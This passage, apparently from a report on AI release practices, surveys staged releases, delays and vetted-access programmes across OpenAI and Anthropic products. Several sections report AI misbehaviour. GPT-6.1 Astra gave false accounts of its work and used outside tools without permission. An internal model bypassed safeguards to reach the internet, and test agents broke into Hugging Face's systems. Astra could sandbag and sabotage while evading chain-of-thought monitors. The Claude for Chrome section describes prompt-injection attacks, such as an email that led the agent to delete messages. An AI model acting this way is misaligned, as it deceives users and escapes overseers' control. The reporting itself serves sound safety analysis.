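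The staging therefore gave little protection. The case for it as a rehearsal is better, mostly because little was lost by waiting. OpenAI wasn't selling GPT-2, and outside researchers could use the smaller versions in the meantime. People learned how badly detectors worked and how little it cost to copy the model. OpenAI also drew up a legal agreement for sharing unreleased models, which other organisations could reuse. But OpenAI went on to the next size every time, so it got no practice at stopping a release.

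Developers rarely repeated the method of publishing larger files in stages. They mostly turned to hosted models with safeguards, which they could gradually open to more people.

### DALL-E 2's waiting list

In April 2022, OpenAI previewed DALL-E 2, which turned written descriptions into pictures. Two months earlier, the company had invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws, and one of their main suggestions was to begin with trusted users only, according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

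OpenAI limited the first group to 400 people so that staff could review the images they made. Analytics India Magazine's *Why is OpenAI slow in releasing its innovation to public* lists 200 OpenAI employees, 165 "company friends", ten creative professionals and a few researchers. The group was not representative of the public, since about nine in ten worked for OpenAI or had a connection to someone who did.

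By May 18 users had made more than 3 million images. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images people downloaded or shared. Reviewers confirmed violations in about 30% of those, or fewer than about 15 of every 100,000 images downloaded or shared. OpenAI then began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from the waiting list.

The figure is good evidence that ordinary prompts did not often produce gore or pornography, because a problem that common would have shown up in 3 million images. It is nearly worthless for predicting deliberate misuse, such as making fake pictures of a politician, because OpenAI had chosen first users who were unlikely to attempt it, including friends of the board.

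The preview did help with bias. Early users reported images that relied on stereotypes, and OpenAI used their reports to help design and test a change to how the system handled prompts that didn't specify race or gender, such as "firefighter". In its own evaluation, OpenAI found that users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. A small release suited this problem because friendly users can notice stereotypes as easily as hostile users can.

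In July OpenAI started inviting a million people to the DALL-E beta. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) said the system would reject uploaded photographs with realistic faces, to prevent deceptive pictures of real people. The ban also stopped users from changing the background of a family photograph. A reconstructive surgeon had been using DALL-E to help patients picture the results of an operation.

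OpenAI lifted the ban in September. According to The Decoder's *DALL-E 2 now lets you upload and edit faces*, the company credited better filters and better abuse detection, and required users to have the consent of anyone in the picture. OpenAI couldn't have learned much about face editing during the ban, because it could count the photographs it rejected but couldn't see what people would have done with them.

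On September 28 OpenAI dropped the waiting list for DALL-E, which had 1.5 million active users by then. VentureBeat pointed out that Midjourney and Stable Diffusion were already open to the public. In November OpenAI let developers build DALL-E into their own products.

OpenAI also tested DALL-E 3, the successor released in 2023, with an early group of users. The company examined more than 100,000 of the group's requests, found pictures of public figures among the results and extended its safeguards, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*. In March 2025 OpenAI replaced DALL-E 3 as ChatGPT's standard image generator with one built into GPT-4o.

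### Claude for Chrome

In August 2025 Anthropic began testing an extension that let Claude work inside a user's web browser, where it could read pages, click buttons and fill in forms. The main danger was prompt injection, as with ChatGPT agent. In one of Anthropic's tests, an email contained instructions to delete the user's messages for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted them without asking.

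Anthropic began its pilot of Claude for Chrome with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. It blocked Claude from financial, adult and pirated-content sites, and by default Claude asked before it bought, published or shared anything sensitive. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* also reports tests from before the pilot, in a mode where Claude acted without most of these confirmations. In 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack, the attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. On a separate set of four attacks that only work in browsers, such as instructions in the title of a tab, the safeguards reduced the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

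Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that anyone should release such a product without complete protection. An attacker can send the same email to thousands of people, so an attack that works about one time in nine can still harm many of them. The small pilot is easier to defend than the rate, since it limited the number of potential victims while the rate was that high.

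Anthropic wanted the pilot to show which sites people visit, what they ask for and what malicious content looks like outside a laboratory. A thousand users can show the first two well. Malicious content is harder to observe because criminals have little reason to design attacks for a product that almost nobody has. The pilot could also show little about theft from bank accounts, since Anthropic had blocked financial sites and asked for testers without sensitive setups.

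If none of the 1,000 users in a pilot suffers an attack, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. Among a million users, that rate would mean about 3,000 victims, or more if attackers try harder once there are more people to rob.

In November 2025 Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers. The extension now used a new model, Opus 4.5, and had better safeguards. An automated attacker that could try 100 times in each test environment now succeeded in 1.4% of attacks. Anthropic wrote that even a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk.

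Anthropic then released Claude in Chrome to everyone on a paid plan in 2026. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in the original test still worked on the newest models, so the company retired the test and had professional attackers supply harder attacks. With all safeguards on, these never succeeded against Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 and succeeded 0.3% of the time against Fable 5, in cases that Anthropic judged low-severity.

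Anthropic also ran the harder test on Opus 4.5, with the best safeguards it had in November 2025, and attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time. The two tests used different attacks, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. But the 1.4% rate that had supported the November expansion clearly depended on which attacks Anthropic had thought to try, and the same could be true of the 0.3% rate.

At general release, Anthropic also stopped requiring users to approve each of Claude's actions. A classifier now checks whether each action matches the user's request, though users can go back to approving actions themselves. Because Anthropic widened access and gave Claude more freedom at the same time, it will be harder to tell which change was responsible if attacks become more common.

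### Conditions for stopping

OpenAI came closest to a stopping rule for GPT-2 in August 2019, when it wrote that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plan to release the full model. It didn't say which findings, or how much malicious use, would be enough. Under a strict reading, Middlebury's propaganda models might have been reason to change the plan, and so might a detector that fell well short of the accuracy OpenAI had asked for.

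For DALL-E 2, OpenAI said it hoped to admit people faster as it learned more and gained confidence in its safety system, but it didn't say what would make it slow down. Anthropic did better by naming a measure. It wanted attack rates "much closer to zero" before it made Claude for Chrome more widely available. The rates fell a long way, but Anthropic hadn't given a target number, so nobody can say whether the 1.4% rate in November met the condition.

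At least one developer has paused a staged release because of problems found while access was limited. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave some of its own staff a model that could work on a task for a long time. The model took unwanted actions of kinds that OpenAI's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, began monitoring the model's full sequence of actions, and then restored limited use. It could do this because the model ran on its own servers and the users were its own employees.

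Lessons from one stage may not apply to the next product. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Nolan that learning from releases works best when they are frequent and differ only slightly. He doubted that OpenAI's future systems would always differ so little.

OpenAI's 2026 case also shows a limit of numerical rules. A promise to stop at a certain attack rate wouldn't have covered failures that nobody had thought to measure. A developer could also make a broader commitment to pause whenever a stage reveals a serious failure that its tests missed, and to disclose its changes publicly before resuming the release.

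## Delaying or cancelling a release

A developer delays a release when it holds a product back to fix or check something but still intends to release it, and cancels a release when it plans no such fix. The two can look the same when announced, because a company that has given up on a product may still call it postponed.

As with a staged release, outsiders can judge a delay only if the developer says what must change before it ends. A company that says only that it needs more time for safety can release the same product a month later, and outsiders won't know whether the month achieved anything. They also need the original release date to know how long users waited.

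### OpenAI's open-weight model

OpenAI planned to release an open-weight model in early summer 2025 but postponed it twice, only the second time for safety reasons. In June, CEO Sam Altman moved the release to later in the summer because, he said, the research team had done something unexpected that was worth the wait. In July, about a week before the new date, he postponed it again for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. He said he didn't know how long this would take.

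OpenAI postponed the release a second time because it couldn't recall the weights once they were out. Any test that could change its decision to release them had to come first.

OpenAI published the weights on August 5, less than four weeks after the second postponement, once the copies it had retrained for misuse stayed below its "High" threshold. A delay like this can succeed even if the tests find nothing alarming and users get the same model a few weeks late, because the developer has better grounds for a decision it can't reverse. But Altman hadn't said in July which result would have stopped the release.

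### Voice Engine

In March 2024 OpenAI announced Voice Engine, a model that can copy a person's voice from a 15-second recording and read out any text in that voice. OpenAI was already using the model for the preset voices in ChatGPT, but it held back the copying feature because it feared impersonation, for example a phone call in which a parent hears their child's voice asking for money.

A few partners could use Voice Engine if they got the speaker's consent and told listeners that the voice was artificial. Doctors in one American health system used it to recreate the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. They worked from a video she had recorded for a school project.

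Patients and fraudsters both want an accurate copy of a voice, so better engineering can't remove the danger. Several of the remedies OpenAI proposed were outside its control, such as banks no longer accepting a voice as proof of identity and the public learning how convincing fake audio could be. OpenAI set no release date and left open whether it would ever offer the model widely.

A year later, Voice Engine was still in a limited preview, although other companies sold voice cloning to the public. By the end of 2025, about 21 months after the announcement, OpenAI was letting only approved business customers create custom voices, and only if the speaker recorded a statement of consent. Requiring this recording addresses the main danger more directly than waiting did, but OpenAI still has to make sure that the same person recorded the consent statement and the voice sample.

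### ChatGPT's adult mode

Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December. OpenAI delayed the launch into 2026, then shelved the plan in March after errors in its age checks and warnings about users' mental health.

OpenAI was already estimating users' ages to decide who should get ChatGPT's safeguards for teenagers. An adult mode makes mistakes in that estimate more serious. A 15-year-old whom the system takes for an adult loses some extra protection in ordinary ChatGPT, but in adult mode could also get sexual conversation on request. Even if the system wrongly classed only 1 in 50 teenagers as adults, 20,000 out of every million would get access.

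OpenAI could reduce these errors by asking every user of adult mode for an identity document, though users would have to give up some privacy. This would not address the warnings about mental health, which also apply to adults, because even an accurate age check does not protect an adult who becomes dependent on a sexual relationship with a chatbot. Adults never received the feature they had been promised, and since the mental health problem had no apparent solution, the outcome was closer to a cancellation than a delay.

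### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's slowing of GPT-6 Astra in 2026 is the best documented of these delays. On August 7 the company said that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model, which was still in development. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* that OpenAI would expand its testing and slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its safety framework required. The company also paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules.

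No OpenAI model had reached the "Critical" level before. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways for a model to qualify. The model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

OpenAI then tested whether Astra was really at that level. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks. But it might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra again did much better than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

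Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and operating system. It built an attack that could run commands on a computer once the browser opened an HTML file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control. OpenAI concluded that the model met the Critical threshold.

These tests covered criminal misuse of Astra. OpenAI was also worried about what the model might do by itself, because other OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym had broken into the real systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It held back certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra until it had made the training environment more secure, and restarted a large one on August 28.

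On September 1 OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical but that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later. OpenAI had therefore confirmed the danger during the delay, and its case for release depended entirely on the repaired safeguards.

Some of the repairs were substantial. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account monitoring still have to catch the remaining 1 in 12 or so. OpenAI also adapted the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its work. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests, while Astra attempted it in none.

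Astra was harder to monitor than the model before it, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI monitors Astra partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, reported that Astra had more control over this text than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed.

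OpenAI argued that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to hide, and that Astra broke security rules less often overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra set off about half as many alarms for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But fewer alarms are weaker evidence of good behaviour when the model is also better at avoiding them. The trap tests are more convincing because they recorded what Astra tried to do.

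OpenAI's condition for release, that the right safeguards be in place, was loose enough to allow this trade-off. If OpenAI had promised in August not to release a model that was harder to monitor than the last one, Astra would not have met that condition.

Users waited at most 27 days, the time between OpenAI's warning and the release. The delay may have been shorter, since OpenAI had not published an earlier release date. The safeguards also inconvenienced users after launch. OpenAI warned that its monitors might slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. ChatGPT users might have to approve an action before the model continued, while for developers who had built Astra into their own software, the task would stop. OpenAI expected more of these interruptions at launch than it ultimately wanted, and at first it limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small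 group of testers.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release because of the model's behavior. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the cancellation on September 28 (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more prone to act without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. For example, such a model might be asked to tidy a customer list, upload it to another company's website, and not tell the user. The two faults are worse together because a user who gets a false report has no reason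 to look for the unauthorised step.

Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised GPT-6 Astra for staying within its authorised scope. Good behaviour in one version evidently doesn't always carry over to the next. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press story, reported that GPT-6.1 had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to weigh this improvement against unauthorised behaviour. The improvement may have contributed to the problem, because a model that keeps trying when something blocks its way will finish more tasks but may also try to get past rules.

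Beaumont called the decision a delay, while Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* implied a delay in its headline but used "chosen not to release" in its summary. Zeff's description fits better because OpenAI announced no plan to repair this model and intended to work on the safety of future, more capable ones. Users got a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, about a month after they would have got GPT-6.1.

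Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" but did not publish the score it would have needed. She did name the two faults, which is more useful than a general appeal to safety because anyone testing GPT-6.2 could check whether it reports its actions truthfully and asks before going beyond its task.

The cancellation also shows that test results could lead OpenAI to drop a product that was nearly ready. OpenAI had not halted GPT-2's staged release or DALL-E 2's preview, but it gave up a more capable model within weeks of launch. It could do so without losing much, because customers still had GPT-6 Astra and a better model was on the way.

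OpenAI had separately paused training of its most advanced models the week before. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) attributes that pause to an internal model that bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Cancelling GPT-6.1 kept a faulty model away from customers but could not have prevented an incident inside the company.

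### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay, but news outlets differed on whether it applied to training or release. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), written for CNN, reported that the company had paused general release. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, described a delay in training of at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported the training delay, despite its headline about release. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the public release was delayed by six weeks.

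All four reports are based on one essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which describes separate decisions about training and release. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage on training on the forum LessWrong. The passage makes clear that Anthropic had meant to start pretraining its next model in November and postponed this until January, a delay of six weeks or more. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, so this model did not yet exist in any usable form.

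In another passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, which it had found were not yet good enough for more capable models. It had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. The six weeks therefore apply only to pretraining. Amodei gave no length for the pause in releases and didn't name the models it affected.

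The release pause resembles the delay of GPT-6 Astra, since the company has a model and is waiting for safeguards against misuse. The training delay was instead meant to give Anthropic time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. Holding back a finished model would do less for either problem, because both can arise before release. A thief can steal unreleased weights, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test.

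Amodei said that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, prompted the training delay. That makes it harder to judge than the cancellation of GPT-6.1, where OpenAI could point to specific faults. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, but he did not say what would satisfy it.

A LessWrong commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had really delayed anything. The commenter suggested that the company might have finished pretraining other models and already planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of their training. Another commenter replied that if Anthropic were presenting its existing plans as a delay, an employee would probably expose it.

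The staff transfers are better evidence that Anthropic was giving something up. Nolan reported that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. A company filling a gap in its schedule wouldn't need to do that. Anthropic has also given outside evaluators, including the nonprofit METR, access to its models similar to an employee's, so they may be able to say whether the delay was genuine.

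People also disagree about how much six weeks matters. Amodei called it very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, instead estimated how much the delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous AI capabilities. A model from his AI forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, put the median effect at only two or three days, which he thought was slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so much of the progress that would have gone into the delayed model can still go into it in January.

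Both could be right, because a six-week delay can erase much of a company's lead over a rival and still hardly change when dangerous models arrive. Lifland expected more from another measure in the essay, a trial in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. He estimated that if the company kept this up throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Unlike the one-time six-week delay, the wait would apply to each new frontier model.

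The delay was also a partial change of course. In February 2026, as Axios reported, Anthropic had weakened an earlier commitment to pause training, arguing that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while others continued. Nine months later, it delayed its own training without waiting for other developers to do the same. Amodei still thinks that stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, and he wants legislation that would slow all AI companies.

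Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company joined the stock market. The essay covered much else, so the rise can't be credited to the delay alone, but investors clearly didn't treat the delay as bad news.

### How the delays compare

| Product | Length | Stated condition for release | What the developer fixed or checked | What users went without |
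|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open-weight model | Under 4 weeks, counting only the safety delay | More safety tests, with no stated pass mark | Whether malicious retraining made it dangerous | A new model to run on their own computers |
| Voice Engine | About 21 months until approved businesses could create custom voices | None that outsiders could measure | Consent recordings and approval of customers | Copies of voices, including for people who had lost their own |
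| ChatGPT's adult mode | No new date when OpenAI shelved it | None that outsiders could measure | Age checks were still making errors | Erotica for adults |
| GPT-6 Astra | At most 27 days after the warning | The "right safeguards" | Refusals, monitoring and security during training | Earlier access, then some uninterrupted work |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled; successor about a month after the planned launch | An unpublished standard for behaviour | Nothing in this model; OpenAI turned to later ones | Better writing and more independent work |
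| Anthropic's next model | At least 6 weeks, before pretraining | Satisfactory progress by January | Security of the weights and alignment, still under way | Nothing yet, but perhaps a later release |
| Anthropic's paused releases | Not stated | Misuse classifiers good enough for more capable models | Classifiers, still under way | New frontier models |

None of these developers published a score that a product had to reach before release. Anthropic came closest because it named the safeguard that had to improve for its paused releases, but outsiders don't know how good the classifiers were or how good they must become. OpenAI published figures for Astra only after deciding to release the model. They show that Astra refused more forbidden requests than its predecessor, but not whether OpenAI would have held it back if it had refused 85% of them.

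Delays were shortest when the developer could do the work itself. OpenAI could retrain copies of its own model or add monitors to Astra within weeks, but it couldn't make banks stop using voice checks, and it had no quick way to learn the true age of everyone using ChatGPT. A developer that announces a short delay for a problem it can't quickly solve itself will probably have to extend the delay, limit access to vetted users or drop the product.

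Users lost least when an older version remained available. Someone who wanted GPT-6.1 for programming could keep using GPT-6 Astra and miss only the improvement. But Voice Engine had no earlier version, so a patient who needed a copy of her own voice had to find another company's product or go without during OpenAI's long delay.

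## Access for vetted users only

Developers restrict access to vetted users mostly for dual-use work, where the wording of a request often doesn't reveal whether the user means harm. A tester hired by a bank to break into its network and a thief who wants to rob the bank can both ask a model to turn the same software flaw into a working attack. If the developer treats them the same, it either leaves the bank untested or gives the thief a working attack.

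Biology has the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can't make without growing the germ the vaccine protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, researchers isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. It would be reasonable for a classifier to block both projects if its only input were the request.

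A developer can vet users with evidence from outside the conversation, such as a passport, a company's registration or a record of published security work. These are harder to fake than a claim of good intentions. But they show who someone is and what they have done, which is only a rough guide to what they will do with the model.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

By April 7, 2026, Mythos Preview had found software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic described three that the software's maintainers had already fixed. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. Automated tests had run that line five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, which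 runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. It found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance.

Anthropic hadn't trained the model on security tasks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Its security skills came from training in coding, reasoning and working independently, so leaving security tasks out of the training was not enough to prevent the danger.

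Anthropic could have put filters around the model, as it did with Fable 5 two months later. But in April it thought its safeguards for detecting and blocking the most dangerous answers still needed work, and it planned to try new ones first on a less dangerous Opus model. Filters are hard to build partly because they have to be precise as well as strong. A filter that blocked all work on software flaws would stop criminals, but also the people trying to fix those flaws.

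Anthropic chose not to keep the model to itself because it wanted the owners of important software to find flaws in that software before other companies had similar models. It wrote in June that it expected many other AI companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, and thought they might release them without safeguards.

### Who joined Project Glasswing

Eleven outside organisations joined Project Glasswing at launch, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software (software whose code anyone can read and reuse). Anthropic also admitted more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model on their own systems and on open-source code.

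Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model, after which participants would have to pay. It also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security, of which $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation and the rest to two projects through the Linux Foundation. The two sums aren't directly comparable because Anthropic values the credits at its own prices and probably spends less than that to supply them.

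On June 2 Anthropic announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, adding industries such as power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked, and estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet security requirements before getting access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also joined.

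### What the partners found and fixed

By May 22, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software, and several told Anthropic they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. It thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

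Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (about 91%) were real, but agreed with the severity rating for only 1,094 (62%).

By then, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws in open-source software to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, gave broader totals of 1,596 flaws reported and 97 fixed.

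Anthropic gave some innocent reasons for the low number. Maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and many of the flaws were still within that period. Some maintainers may also have fixed flaws without announcing it. But the company admitted that it was adding to the workload of maintainers who already had too much to do. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report bugs more slowly.

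Companies that fixed their own code moved faster, even with a weaker model, because they didn't have to wait for a volunteer to read a report. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs, customers used Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. Much of the world's shared software had too few people to check and repair flaws, so a model that was better at finding them added to the backlog.

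The results for curl, a program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and televisions, were less impressive. In May its maintainers received a Mythos report that listed five "confirmed" security flaws in about 178,000 lines of code. After several hours of checking, they accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about 20 bugs that weren't classified as security flaws, with few false alarms among them.

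Curl's lead developer concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing, since other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months. That comparison somewhat understates Mythos's ability because the earlier tools had already removed the easier bugs. Curl is also among the most heavily tested programs of its kind, so its result is weak evidence about neglected software. Still, the result suggests that maintainers who had already used publicly available AI tools thoroughly had less to gain from special access.

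Outsiders had trouble checking Anthropic's larger totals. In an early count, the security company VulnCheck found 40 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws that credited Anthropic's researchers, and only one that explicitly named Glasswing. These counts are consistent with the figure of 10,000, because entries usually appear only after a fix and don't have to include the tool that found the flaw. For unpatched flaws, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from a document. Once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the company had written them down earlier. Until then, outsiders can't tell from a hash whether the flaw is real or serious.

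### Mythos 5 and tools with a hidden model

The version of Mythos 5 that Glasswing members got in June lacked Fable 5's cybersecurity filters. Anthropic planned to give a few biologists a different version, with the biology and chemistry filters removed and the cybersecurity filters still on. Removing only the filters that interfere with each group's work limits the damage if someone abuses their access. A power company's security team, for example, doesn't need help with virology.

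Anthropic still monitors members who have passed the checks. It keeps all traffic on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. It has promised to delete the data afterwards in almost all cases, to log every time an employee looks at it, and not to train models on it.

In August Anthropic began offering limited use of Claude Mythos 5 to customers it hadn't approved for direct access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting someone give the model instructions directly. Business customers could now have Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security and get a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but they couldn't ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic was also working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products in the same way.

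This lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because attackers can also use a list of flaws. Anthropic intends the tool for code that the customer owns, but someone could instead scan a copy of a popular open-source program to find its flaws, then write the attack with another model.

### The Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program already gave security professionals its Opus and Sonnet models with fewer restrictions. On October 6, Anthropic added Mythos models and divided the program into three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms.

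| Tier | Who can apply | What applicants must show | What it unlocks | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity, the nature of their security work, and secure logins | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, checking whether a flaw is real | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | All that, plus background checks, company-controlled devices and proof of professional testing | Authorised break-in tests and writing attack tools | 75 |
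| Specialized Access | Organisations | All that, plus authority to test critical systems and a reason why Red Team Access isn't enough | Test attacks on systems such as power grids and transfers between banks | 25 |

Checks take longer when the stakes are higher. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access in two days and for Red Team Access in two weeks, but Red Team reviews have taken longer because of high demand. It sets no target for Specialized Access, where it reviews each organisation together with the US government. Glasswing members move to this tier without a new review for current models.

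An individual applying for Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm applying for Red Team Access can cite accreditation from a recognised body or public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm with neither needs a year-old business registration, at least two certified testers, and evidence of recent work, among other things. For some of the security controls, such as background checks, Anthropic only requires organisations to attest that they have them.

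Approval covers work on the applicant's own systems. A firm that wants to test its clients' systems needs separate permission, and it may give those clients only finished work that its staff have reviewed. Anthropic still forbids extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data at every tier. Filters for other subjects, including biology, stay on. Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data unless they have an exemption, and by default people review requests that its automated systems flag. The company can narrow or withdraw access at any time.

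### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI also offers vetted access for cybersecurity, through programmes called Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described a two-tier system like Anthropic's, in which OpenAI vets researchers and organisations before giving them models that could speed up their defensive work. OpenAI also restricted GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber functions at launch in September.

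OpenAI set up a separate scheme for biology, open to institutions that already have a service agreement with it. *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says the company considers an institution's biosafety and security controls, among other things, before offering a less restricted version of its services. OpenAI acknowledges that its usual safeguards can hinder beneficial research. But because the scheme requires an agreement, it excludes independent biologists regardless of the quality of their projects.

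### The Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted users access to restricted biology features, as the Cyber Verification Program does for security. Even after Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's biology filters in August, Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so a company designing drugs could hardly use it for its main work.

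Approved scientists instead use Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1, given open-source design tools, designed proteins meant to attach to 12 chosen targets, an early step in making many drugs. Nearly half of the designs worked in the laboratory, compared with a typical rate of 10% to 15%.

The programme lifts the safeguards that obstruct professional research and development but keeps all others, including those on hacking. Anthropic developed it with the US government and admitted the first participants before opening it to the wider field. Anthropic has published much less about what biologists must prove than about what security testers must, so applicants and critics have little basis for judging the biology checks.

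Those checks may also need to keep out governments, which is harder. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes. A state can employ real scientists with a laboratory, publications and a plausible civilian project, so checking credentials will keep out a lone extremist with no training far more reliably than a government.

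### Large firms before small ones

The first Glasswing partners included some of the richest companies in the world, which could already afford excellent security teams. Anthropic's defence is that many other people depend on their software. When Microsoft or a Linux Foundation project fixes a flaw, a small clinic that has never heard of Mythos benefits too. If access is scarce, it makes sense to start with the organisations whose fixes protect the most people.

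But the clinic is protected only if it installs the update. If it runs an old version, or software that a local company wrote for it, it gets no protection from Glasswing and still faces attackers with better tools. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even after the June expansion, only about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview.

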